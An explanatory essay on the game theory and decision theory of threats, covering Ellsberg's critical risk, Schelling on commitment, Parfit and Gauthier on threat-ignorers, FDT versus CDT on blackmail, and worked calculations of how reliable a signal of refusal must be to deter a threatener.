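# How an agent can show a threatener that it will not give in

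## Threats, targets and the problem of telling them apart

In a threat, one side, the threatener, demands something from another, the target, and announces that it will harm the target if the target refuses. Kidnappers, blackmailers and governments that issue ultimatums make threats. In the 1950s, economists including Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg began to treat threats as a kind of game. They mostly asked how a threatener can make a target believe the threat. Targets have a similar problem in making a threatener believe they will refuse. Threateners gain from targets who give in and lose on targets who refuse, so a target who will refuse wants the threatener to know this beforehand. But a target who will give in also wants the threatener to believe it will refuse.

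### Demand, answer, execution

A threat game has three steps. The threatener makes a demand and names the harm that will follow a refusal. The target then complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either does the harm or does nothing. Ellsberg (1968) described the game in this form in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959.

*Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, by Casselman, retells one of Ellsberg's cases, a bank robbery. In December 1958 an elderly woman pushed a note through a teller's window in New York. She wrote that she had acid in her glass and two men in the building, and that she would throw the acid in the teller's face unless he filled a bag with fives, tens and twenties. He gave her $3,420.

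Whether that was sensible depends on how likely the woman seemed to throw the acid. Suppose that complying leaves the teller 20 units worse off, and that refusing leaves him 100 units worse off if she throws the acid and no worse off if she walks away. If she throws it with probability *p*, refusing leaves him 100*p* units worse off on average, which is more than 20 when *p* is above one fifth. Ellsberg called this threshold the victim's critical risk. The teller could therefore think she was quite unlikely to throw the acid and still have good reason to hand over the money.

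A calm teller might still have doubted her. Once he has refused, as Tim Harford points out in *The art of blackmail* (2013), she does best to pick up the glass and try another bank, since throwing acid would only get her a longer prison sentence. (When the police caught her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water.) Ellsberg thought that threats generally have this "built-in implausibility" because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the threatener has no incentive to do the harm either before or after the target answers. She does have an incentive to bind herself in advance, because if the target believes the threat, she will probably never have to carry it out.

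Ellsberg listed four ways to make an implausible threat believable. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down. She can leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do. Or she can be irrational, or appear to be, as in Ellsberg's example of Hitler.

### Alice and Bob

Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* has a cleaner example than the bank. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Both care only about money and value every dollar equally.

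In this game, the threatener demands D = 1,000 from the target. Carrying out the threat would harm the target by H = 10,000 and cost the threatener c = 500. Making the threat costs nothing.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
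| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The last two rows illustrate Ellsberg's point. After a refusal, Alice is $500 better off if she walks away. Bob's critical risk is D/H, or one tenth, so if he considers only this encounter, he does better to pay whenever he thinks the chance that she will press is above one tenth.

We can ignore the last row from here on, because we assume that Alice has made her threat credible, by one of Ellsberg's methods or some other. If Bob refuses, she will press the button, and he knows it. This assumption is generous to Alice, but Bob's reputation matters only when it holds. If Bob knew that she would back down, he could refuse without risk whatever sort of person he was, and Alice would learn nothing useful by studying him.

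### Threats, warnings and trades

Many demands of the form "do this or you will suffer" are not threats in this sense. A useful test is to compare what the speaker has after doing the harm with what she would have had if she had never made the demand. Alice ends with $9,500 instead of $10,000, so she is making a threat. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying then lets the flat to someone who does pay, which leaves him better off than housing the tenant for free, so his demand for rent is not a threat. Commenters under Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* use rent and mortgages to make this point. Someone who stops paying the mortgage because they have resolved never to give in to threats has mistaken the lender's demand for a threat and will lose the house.

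Announcements like the landlord's are closer to warnings. Schelling's example is a firm that says it will cut its price if its competitor does. The firm is only reporting its own incentives, and the competitor is better off for knowing them. Schiller draws a similar distinction in *Is that a threat?*. A warning informs people about the game they are already playing, while a threat tries to change the game. If you step onto a rope bridge and I shout that it will break, I have warned you. Schiller admits that the distinction can be unclear. Suppose I shout that I will push you off, and I had decided to do so long before you arrived. I am telling you a fact, but I still have a choice to make after you step forward. The cost test helps here if someone knows my payoffs. If pushing you off leaves me worse off than if I had kept quiet and let you cross, it is a threat.

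The test needs a correction, because a threatener can alter herself, or hire somebody, so that doing the harm no longer feels like a cost. Schelling mentions handing the authority to punish to sadists. The commenters under Samin's post discuss the same trick using boulders. A driver who swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill has not given in to it. But an agent that makes itself as unstoppable as a boulder because it expects drivers to swerve is making a threat. The comparison therefore has to start from the threatener's incentives before she changed them, and a target may find it hard to check what those were.

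Trade is harder to distinguish from threats than it looks because, as Baumann observes, the payoffs match. In both cases, two sides settle on a sum that leaves each better off than if the talks fail. The difference is the starting point. A baker who keeps the loaf when a customer will not pay leaves the customer where he was, whereas Alice leaves Bob with nothing if he refuses. Baumann calls this starting point the "default option". It might be whatever each side would have done if it were simply looking after its own interests, but he concedes that the idea is vague. For example, some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If a perfectly selfish person would walk past by default, such a law is technically extortion, although most people are glad to have it. Alice and Bob's case is clearer, because she would have no reason to press the button if she were not making a demand.

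A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Pressing Alice's button would hurt Bob twenty times as much as it would hurt her, but Schelling imagines a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The driver would come off worse, and the threat may still succeed if the other driver believes it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also rejects the common view that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the person who makes it.

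### Refusers and yielders

Suppose Bob is either a refuser, whose policy is to refuse threats, or a yielder, whose policy is to pay. Alice can see Bob's bank balance, but she can't see which of the two he is. Game theorists call a private fact like this, which the other side would like to know, a player's type.

If the threatener knew which targets would yield, she would threaten only those, because threatening a yielder earns her $1,000 and threatening a refuser loses her $500. When she is unsure, she has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss, and threatening stops being worthwhile once the probability of refusal is high enough.

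Bob's outcome depends on what Alice believes about him when she decides. If he is a refuser and she recognises this, he keeps his $10,000. If she mistakes him for a yielder, he loses all of it and she loses $500, which is the worst result in the table for both of them. So a policy of refusing helps Bob only if Alice learns of it in time, and if he keeps it secret he ends up worse off than if he had paid. Schelling wrote that a target who seems too obstinate to heed a threat may deter it, and that real obstinacy may work better than pretended obstinacy because it is more convincing. If it fails to convince, both sides lose. He also insisted that the target show obstinacy before the threatener commits herself, since it does no good once she no longer has a choice.

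The yielder also has a reason to look stubborn. If Alice recognises him as a yielder, he pays $1,000. If she takes him for a refuser, he pays nothing, and she never finds out that he would have paid. Both kinds of Bob therefore want Alice to believe they will refuse, the refuser to save $10,000 and the yielder to save $1,000. Baumann points out that targets want to look as though they will not give in, and threateners as though they will follow through, whatever their real policies are. An observer should therefore change her mind only as far as the evidence warrants.

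### Signals and commitments

That evidence consists of signals. A signal is anything observable that one type is more likely to show than the other. Suppose nine in ten refusers have some visible habit, but only three in ten yielders do. When Alice notices the habit in Bob, the odds that he is a refuser triple, though he could still be a yielder.

Anyone can say "I never pay." If yielders say it as readily as refusers, it is not a signal in this sense, and Alice should treat Bob as she would have if he had kept silent. Game theorists call this outcome pooling. The outcome is separating if the types send different signals, so that Alice can tell them apart. Yielders who imitate refusers push the game towards pooling, which hurts refusers because Alice cannot tell that they mean what they say.

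Unlike a signal, which affects what Alice believes about Bob, a commitment affects what Bob will do when the demand comes. An agent makes a commitment by removing some of his own later options or attaching a penalty to them. Schelling illustrates this with an imaginary culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. Whoever says them first while haggling has made a final offer, which the other side can only accept or refuse. He then supposes that only members of a cult treat the words as binding. If everybody knows who the members are, a member who says "$16,000, cross my heart" has committed himself, while an outsider who answers "$19,000" is only bargaining. If nobody could tell members from outsiders, outsiders would have good reason to use the phrase too.

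Schelling also considers the case where the two sides bargain by post. The oath binds the writer when he signs, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Two people can then sign incompatible final offers on the same day, and there is no sale. For a commitment to influence someone else, the agent has to make sure that the other person learns of it, and believes it, before she makes a commitment of her own. However firmly Bob commits to refusing, Alice will still threaten him if she does not know about his commitment, and he will then be unable to pay.

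### Two ways of choosing, and a quarrel over a word

Whether Bob is a refuser or a yielder can depend on how he makes decisions in general. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best consequences from now on. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums it up as "Choose the action with the best causal effect," and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as the modern academic standard. If Bob follows CDT, then once Alice has made her threat, he reasons that he can't undo it and that $1,000 is less than $10,000, so he pays.

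*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of his decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting that output's effect on anyone who predicts him. If Alice can foresee how Bob reasons, and his reasoning ends in refusal, she will not bother to threaten him. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related. Its agent keeps to the policy that looked best before he learned the particulars of his situation, even when those include a very convincing threat.

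The theories do not correspond exactly to the types. A follower of CDT who sees the danger early enough may become a refuser by binding himself never to pay. A follower of FDT does not have deterrence as a reason to refuse if his policy does not affect whether Alice threatens him.

An economist may call Bob an "irrational type" for refusing Alice's demand, while an FDT theorist may call him a "rational agent" for the same refusal. Economists often use their label because, at the moment of choice, the refuser gives up $10,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count resistance to extortion among FDT's merits, and they reject the standard reply that problems with predictors merely reward irrationality.

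## Refusing as a policy, and whether it is rational

Before Alice threatens Bob, she wants to know what he will do if she demands $1,000 and he believes that she will press the button. Whether his response would be rational is a separate question, which she doesn't need to answer. She is trying to learn his policy, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* defines as a map from whatever an agent might observe to the action it would take. Bob's policy covers Alice's demand, a demand for $1, and a demand from someone who is obviously bluffing, and he may refuse in one case and pay in another. He has to show Alice the part of his policy that applies to the threat she has in mind.

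### The mechanical blackmail problem

Yudkowsky and Soares use a story about a blackmailer to argue for refusing. She has information that incriminates both her and her target, and she has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she first predicts what he would do on receiving her letter, and she starts the program only if she expects him to pay. By the time he reads the letter, she can no longer back down. In the terms of the threat game, D is $1,000, and H and c are both $1,000,000.

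Suppose the blackmailer's predictions are perfect. A target who follows CDT opens the letter, sees that the program is already running, and pays, as Bob would. She sent the letter because she foresaw that he would pay. If someone had earlier offered to sell him a way to bind himself to refuse, he would have bought it.

A target who follows FDT asks what would happen if his decision procedure, given the letter, answered "pay" or "refuse". The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, so in his reasoning it changes with the answer. If the answer is "pay", she starts the program and he loses $1,000, but if it is "refuse", she doesn't start it and he loses nothing. His policy is therefore to refuse, and he never gets a letter.

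The case gets harder when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose she has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay.

| Target's policy | Chance that the program runs | Loss if it runs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 0.0009 | $1,000,000 | $900 |

The follower of FDT still refuses. He does so even with the letter in his hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that he is about to lose a million dollars. He is comparing the two rows of the table, and refusing costs $100 less on average. If the probability of a mistake were 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and he would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second figure as 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

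### What a label leaves open

Alice therefore can't conclude that Bob will refuse just from learning that he follows FDT. She also needs to know how accurate he thinks her predictions are, and perhaps how she makes them. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) points out that people can predict each other without modelling anyone's decision procedure, for example by noticing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. He argues that a follower of FDT would treat this as a mere statistical pattern and choose as CDT recommends. If that is right, Bob will pay if Alice threatens him because he is Scottish and Scots usually pay, although he would have refused a blackmailer who had modelled his reasoning.

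Bob's answer also depends on what he cares about, so knowing that he follows CDT isn't enough to determine it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Stormy threatens to reveal an indiscretion of Donald's, even though doing so would hurt them both. CDT recommends that Donald pay if he cares only about his own comfort, but refuse if he is proud and would rather see them both hurt than submit. Schwarz concludes that a vengeful follower of CDT will face blackmail about as rarely as a follower of FDT.

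A follower of CDT who binds himself never to pay has to do so in time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates this with a problem called retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of the original source code of an AI system that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident of being paid. The system knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. It would do well to be the kind of system that rewrites itself to refuse, because the researcher could foresee this from the original code and would leave it alone.

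But if the system follows CDT, it reasons that nothing it does now can change the copy. If the virus comes anyway, a refuser will lose $150 million and a yielder $100 million, so the system stays a yielder. In one version of the problem, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being made a refuser. An agent that follows CDT therefore has to commit to refusing before the threatener collects her evidence about it.

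### The bomb and the coconut

Many philosophers accept that a policy of refusing can be worth having, but deny that this makes it rational to refuse once a threat has arrived. Derek Parfit argued for this position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined people who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves and who are transparent, meaning that others can read their dispositions with certainty.

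Among such people, a person can gain by becoming what Parfit called a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when this hurts him. Everyone will believe him and give in as long as giving in is better for them than the threatened harm. He could make slaves of them, provided he left their lives worth living. They can protect themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, refusers who ignore every threat however much they suffer for it. The threat-fulfiller doesn't want to harm himself for nothing, so he leaves a transparent threat-ignorer alone.

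The main example in Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) is Your Fatal Threat. Two transparent people live on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb, who plans to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set it off. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, which is the only way he can stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says that she will blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. If he ignores her, as he is now disposed to do, they will both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for him to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would be irrational for him to ignore this threat.

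### Gauthier's three principles

Parfit's opponent was the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent. Gauthier was mainly interested in promises. People make beneficial agreements with someone they trust and exclude someone who would break his word whenever it suited him. An agent would do even better by seeming trustworthy and cheating, but Gauthier argued that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions imperfectly but well enough to make deceit risky. He concluded that it is best to be trustworthy, and so rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. If this argument works for promises, it should also work for ignoring threats. Parfit uses the island case to test three versions of Gauthier's view.

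According to principle (A), it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. The islander had excellent reasons for becoming a threat-ignorer, so (A) implies that it is rational for him to refuse the coconut, even though he knows that the bomb will kill him. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later gave up the principle.

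Under principle (B), it is rational to act on a disposition if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. This allows the islander to give in, since he can see from the fatal threat that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the islander would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying some fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition then did make his life go better, and (B) implies that he should let the bomb go off. Parfit also adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so the islander will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. The only remaining argument for refusing is that the disposition once saved his life, and Parfit does not think that is a reason to die. He adds that even on Gauthier's view the islander should now try to lose the disposition, and asks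 why it must be rational to act on a disposition that it would be irrational to keep.

Perhaps the islander should have chosen a less crude disposition, such as ignoring threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Gauthier answered that any such exception might have made the disposition less valuable to begin with. This seems right when the threatener can see the target's disposition, because she will threaten disaster if she sees that he gives in to such threats.

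Under principle (C), it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now. This no longer requires the islander to refuse, so Parfit's example does not refute it. He objects instead that (C) ruins Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but if they can later break it quickly and in secret, they would do better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to do so. (C) implies that breaking the promise would then be rational. A refuser who lives by (C) has a similar problem, because he will drop his policy as soon as a serious threat arrives. If the threatener can foresee this, the policy doesn't protect the refuser.

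Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, illustrates the change with nuclear deterrence. The head of a superpower faces an enemy who can see her character, so she can't bluff. If she sincerely intends to retaliate, he is less likely to attack. In 1984, Gauthier held that this made it rational for her to form the intention, and to retaliate if the enemy attacked anyway. By 1994, Gauthier held that it is never rational to act on an intention if doing so leaves you worse off than if you had never formed it. Retaliation fails this test because it only adds to the harm. Bob's refusal would fail it too if Alice threatened him anyway, since he would lose $10,000 instead of $1,000. MacIntosh objects that the later theory protects the leader from an unlikely disaster by exposing her to a near-certain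 one, because she can expect an attack if she doesn't intend to retaliate.

### Is the policy worth having?

The dispute becomes clearer if we separate three questions. Is the policy of refusing worth having? Is it rational to follow the policy once a threat has been made? And can a target who thinks refusing is irrational still convince a threatener that he will refuse?

Parfit, MacAskill, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a policy of refusing can be worth having, but how often it is depends on whom the agent meets. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, points out that a disposition that earns an agent a million dollars from one predictor can lose him a million if he meets a demon who rewards the opposite disposition. A commenter replied that such demons are rare, whereas people judge each other's characters every day before deciding whom to trust. The value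 of refusing likewise depends on how many of the threateners an agent meets look at a target's policy before they make a threat.

### Is it rational to act on it?

Parfit and Schwarz both say that refusing as a policy is not rational. In Schwarz's example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you are already facing blackmail and can't choose not to be.

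MacAskill turns this intuition into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. The test case has no threatener. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb on the left because she predicted that you would go right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends going left even though you can see the bomb, because an agent whose procedure gives that answer will almost certainly find no bomb there and save $100.

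MacAskill would judge agents and acts separately. On his view, refusing blackmail may be the wrong act even if the right kind of person to be is one who refuses. Schmied notes that supporters of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the refusal itself is correct.

The reasoning that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to the blackmail letter also gives FDT a reply to Parfit. Parfit compares a coconut with death because he takes the threat as given. A follower of FDT asks how his whole life would have gone if his decision procedure led him to give in to such threats. The threatener can read him, so she would have been threatening him all along, and he would have been her slave. Giving in therefore means years of forced labour as well as the loss of a coconut, while refusing means a small chance of being killed when she has a lapse. He therefore refuses if lapses are rare enough, even when the bomb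 is in front of him, and gives in if they are common.

However, in Parfit's example, unlike the blackmail case, the threatener spoke in a moment of forgetfulness, which might have happened whatever the target's policy was. If he can recognise such lapses, he could make it his policy to refuse every threat except those that come from one. This would deter her just as well and save his life, so FDT may well agree with Parfit that he should hand over the coconut. The exception is safe on the island because she is transparent too and can't fake a lapse. Among ordinary people, a threatener could pretend to have forgotten whom she was dealing with. A similar exception would be self-defeating in the mechanical blackmail problem, because if the target paid whenever the blackmailer wrongly expected him to pay, she would be right to expect it.

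Abram Demski, in a comment under MacAskill's essay, defends UDT on similar grounds. He scores a policy by how well it does on average, using the probabilities the agent had before learning which situation he was in. The two-box story implies that someone who would go left almost never finds a bomb there, and Demski thinks the score should include all the cases where there is no bomb. MacAskill doesn't see why an agent should care how he would have done in situations he now knows he isn't in. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

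FDT also requires agents to suppose that their decision procedure gives an answer it doesn't actually give, which is like supposing that a sum has a different total. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good theory of how to reason from such an impossible supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares list this as an open problem.

The argument was still going on in 2026, and some of it is about words. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests keeping the theories' recommendations but describing them as a way of cooperating with your past self. LessWrong is the web forum where much of the work on these theories appeared. The essay quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of the disagreement is over what words like "right" mean. In a comment, one reader objects to giving up the word "rational" so early.

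### Will the threatener believe it?

A threatener doesn't have to take a side in this debate, because she only needs to predict what the target will do. On Parfit's view, the islander would be irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut, but the threatener can see that he would refuse, so she normally leaves him alone. A signal therefore works if it shows that the target will refuse, even if refusing would be irrational.

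The target's own opinion about rationality can matter, though. Suppose Bob thinks refusing would be irrational once Alice has threatened him, and he always does what he thinks is rational. If Alice knows both things, she knows he will give in. Believing that a policy of refusing would be good for him won't help Bob, because he doesn't have that policy.

Gauthier thought that nobody can rationally intend to do something he believes will be irrational. In 1984, Parfit similarly granted, for the sake of argument, that people could not become threat-ignorers, or convince others that they were, unless they believed that ignoring threats was rational. By 2001, he thought it implausible that this is always so, since a person might use hypnosis or a drug to make himself disposed to ignore threats. But he conceded that acquiring this disposition might be easier for someone who believed that ignoring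 threats was rational, since that person might simply decide to ignore them.

It is hard to make yourself believe something merely because the belief would be useful, and its usefulness doesn't make it true. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people if they believe that an act is rational only when the agent is named Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. That belief would be rewarded but still false. But a false belief deters threats as well as a true one does, as long as the target acts on it and the threatener knows that the target will.

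MacIntosh describes another way a refuser can fail to be convincing, which he calls the reversion problem. Suppose Bob always adopts whatever disposition will serve him best from then on. Before Alice decides whether to threaten him, that is the disposition to refuse. Once she has made her threat, it is too late to deter her, and he does better to become disposed to yield. Alice can foresee that he will switch, so his disposition to refuse doesn't deter her from making the threat.

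MacIntosh's solution is for Bob to change what he wants. If he comes to care more about not giving in than about his $10,000, refusing serves his desires both before and after the threat, and he has no reason to switch to giving in. He would then resemble the proud version of Donald, except that he acquired his pride on purpose. Binding can also prevent the switch. In Schwarz's sense, an agent who has bound himself makes no decision when the moment comes and carries out his plan automatically, so he can refuse even if he would never have decided to. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines the less drastic idea that a rational agent may simply not reconsider a plan he has already made.

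Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of FDT doesn't have the reversion problem. When he reads the letter, he doesn't want to switch to CDT just this once, because he reasons that a procedure that allowed such switches would attract more blackmail. If Alice can verify that Bob reasons this way and thinks she rarely misjudges people, she can expect him to refuse. If she hears only that he admires FDT, she has learned much less, because people can admire a theory and still pay when threatened.

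## How reliable a signal must be

Alice will seldom have proof of Bob's policy. More often she notices a sign that is more common among refusers than yielders, and she has to decide how much weight to give it. We can use the amounts in the threat game to calculate two different thresholds: how reliable the sign must be before Alice leaves Bob alone, and how reliable it must be before Bob is better off as a refuser than as a yielder.

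### When Alice stops threatening

Let *q* be the probability that Bob will refuse, as Alice sees it. If she threatens him, she gains D with probability 1 − *q* and loses c with probability *q*, so her average gain is

(1 − *q*)D − *q*c.

This is positive only when *q* is below D/(D + c). For Alice the threshold is 1,000/1,500, or 2/3. Threatening is worthwhile for her even if the target is somewhat more likely to refuse than to pay, because a payment earns her twice what a refusal costs her.

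Suppose that 20% of targets are refusers. Before Alice sees any sign, the odds that Bob is one are 1 to 4, and she will spare him only if they rise above 2 to 1. A sign multiplies the odds by how many times more likely a refuser is to show it than a yielder is. Rising from 1/4 to above 2 takes a factor of more than 8, so a refuser must be more than eight times as likely as a yielder to show the sign. If a sign only tripled the odds, Alice would think Bob 43% likely to refuse and would still threaten him.

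A sign below the threshold therefore protects nobody. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) found a similar cut-off in simulations of a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Followers of FDT received a noisy sign of each opponent's type and cooperated only if the opponent was likely enough to be another follower. When the sign was right 60% of the time or less, they ignored it and never cooperated. When it was right about 65% of the time, they eventually took over the population.

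### When refusing pays

Now suppose the sign is good enough that Alice spares targets who show it and threatens those who don't. A refuser loses H each time she threatens him, and a yielder loses D. If she threatens refusers with probability *r* and yielders with probability *y*, refusing is the better policy when *r*H < *y*D, or *r*/*y* < D/H. For Bob, D/H is 1/10, so refusing is better for him only if Alice threatens refusers less than a tenth as often as she threatens yielders.

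The table applies both conditions to three signs, again with 20% refusers.

| Refusers who show the sign | Yielders who show it | Chance that a target who shows it is a refuser | What Alice does when she sees it | Refuser's average loss | Yielder's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 83% | Spares him | $500 | $950 |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | Spares him | $1,000 | $900 |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | Threatens him | $10,000 | $1,000 |

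In the middle row, the sign changes Alice's behaviour but is too unreliable to leave refusers better off than yielders. Out of 100 targets, 18 refusers and 8 yielders show it. If Alice threatened all 26, she would collect $8,000 and spend $9,000 on pressing the button, so she spares them. But 2 of the 20 refusers don't show the sign, and each loses $10,000. The average loss across all refusers is therefore $1,000, which is more than the average yielder loses.

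Alice cares mainly about how many yielders show the sign, while Bob, if he is a refuser, cares about how often refusers fail to show it. If 60% of refusers and only 1% of yielders show the sign, it is very strong evidence that someone who shows it is a refuser, but refusers lose $4,000 on average and yielders lose $990. If every refuser and 10% of yielders showed it, the evidence would be much weaker, but Alice would still heed it and refusers would lose nothing.

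Baumann compares the same amounts in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, but without signals. He suggests that extortion works well only if D/c is above 1, D/(H − D) is below 1 and H/c is above 1. For Alice these ratios are 2, 1/9 and 20. The first ratio is her threshold written as odds. The third condition follows from the other two, because if D is larger than c and H is more than twice D, H must be larger than c.

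Alice is easier to deter if Bob can retaliate. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, c rises to $2,500 and H to $11,000. Alice's threshold falls from 67% to 29%, and a sign will deter her if it is just 1.6 times as likely to come from a refuser as from someone who would give in. But a refuser whom she misjudges now loses more, so D/H falls to 1/11 and the standard for Bob becomes slightly stricter.

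### Huge harms and small demands

Suppose Alice's button would cost Bob $1,000,000 and nothing else changes. H doesn't appear in her threshold, so she still spares targets who show the 95/5 sign. But refusers now lose $50,000 on average, while yielders still lose $950. D/H has fallen to 1/1,000, so if the sign is equally accurate for both types, refusers lose less than yielders only when it is wrong less than about once in a thousand cases. The blackmailer imagined by Yudkowsky and Soares, with her error rate of 0.0009, only just meets this standard. When the harm is death and the demand is money, hardly any ordinary sign of character is so reliable, so stubborn people could deter most threats and still do worse on average than people who yield.

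Baumann leaves open what happens when the threatener can choose the size of the threat and the demand. Part of the answer follows from the two conditions. If carrying out a more harmful threat would be no worse for Alice, she should increase the harm, because this weakens the case for being a refuser without lowering her threshold. If carrying it out would be worse for her, her threshold falls.

Small demands have a similar drawback for Alice. Baumann thinks Bob might well pay if she asked for only $10, since that is trivial next to losing everything. But D/(D + c) would then be about 2%. If 20% of targets refuse demands of any size, she would lose money by demanding $10 from targets at random, and would have to demand more than $125 to profit.

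Paying may not prevent the harm, though we have assumed so far that it does. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a firm that helps victims of online extortion, describes one such case. When police took down the ransomware gang LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept stolen data after promising to delete it. A yielder's loss is then D plus any harm that follows anyway. If Alice pressed the button on one in ten of the people who had paid her, each threat would cost a yielder $1,900 on average. Refusing would then be cheaper even with the 90/10 sign, because refusers would lose $1,000 on average and yielders $1,710.

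### Misreadings and pretenders

Alice may also miss a sign that is there or see one that isn't. Suppose she makes each mistake 5% of the time with the 95/5 sign. She then sees it in 90.5% of refusers and 9.5% of yielders. The sign is still reliable enough for her to act on, but refusers lose $950 on average and yielders $905. Even this small error rate removes the refusers' advantage, and it costs Alice very little, so she has no strong reason to look more closely.

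Yielders who deliberately copy the sign can also destroy the protection it gives refusers. In the example of 100 targets, 19 refusers show the 95/5 sign, and their refusals would cost Alice $9,500 if she threatened them. If nine yielders show the sign too, she could collect only $9,000 from them, so she leaves the whole group alone. If a tenth yielder copies it, she could collect $10,000, so threatening the group becomes profitable. The ten yielders then pay $1,000 each, as they would have without copying the sign, and the 19 refusers lose everything they have.

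The same pattern appears when harmless animals copy the warning colours of poisonous ones. According to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, such mimicry lowers the mimics' risk of attack and raises the risk for the species they copy. When colours become unreliable, predators may taste the prey before deciding whether to eat it. A threatener who met too many agents only pretending that they would not give in would likewise look for a second sign.

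### When the share of refusers is unknown

Alice has to estimate the 20% share of refusers herself, but with the 95/5 sign an error matters little. The sign multiplies or divides the odds that a target is a refuser by 19, so she threatens only targets without it whenever refusers make up between about 10% and 97% of targets. Below that range she threatens everybody, since even a target with the sign is less than two-thirds likely to be a refuser. Above it she threatens nobody. If she is unsure of the share, she can use her average estimate when she deals with a single target.

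The uncertainty is more serious for Bob, because he may not know what a particular threatener believes. Suppose that one threatener in twenty thinks refusers are too rare for the sign to matter, and threatens everyone, while the other nineteen behave like Alice. A refuser's average loss rises from $500 to $975, while a yielder's rises only from $950 to $952.50. Refusers now lose more on average than yielders, even though 95% of threateners respond to the sign as Bob would like.

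The two conditions can also undermine each other over time. If refusing doesn't pay and people choose their policies by results, refusers become rarer. Once their share drops below about 10%, Alice stops heeding the 95/5 sign as well, and the remaining refusers lose their protection.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that committing first brings no advantage if the other side observes your choice with even slight noise. The problem arises when Alice is certain of Bob's policy before she looks. Suppose she is sure that Bob has bound himself to refuse. If the sign of this is missing, she blames the noise and leaves him alone. She would therefore leave him alone even if he hadn't bound himself, so he won't bind himself if doing so has any downside, and she was wrong to be sure.

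The argument depends on Alice being certain. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) describes a reply by the economists van Damme and Hurkens, who allowed the players to randomise. In one resulting outcome, the first mover usually commits himself and the other side takes the signal into account. As the noise shrinks, this outcome approaches the one under perfect observation. Hidden differences between people can have a similar effect. Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* notes that Maggi (1999) recovered the first mover's advantage by assuming that his choice depends on private information that doesn't affect the other side's payoff. Bob's pride is information of this kind, since Alice cares only about whether he pays. If some Bobs are proud and some aren't, she has a reason to look at the sign.

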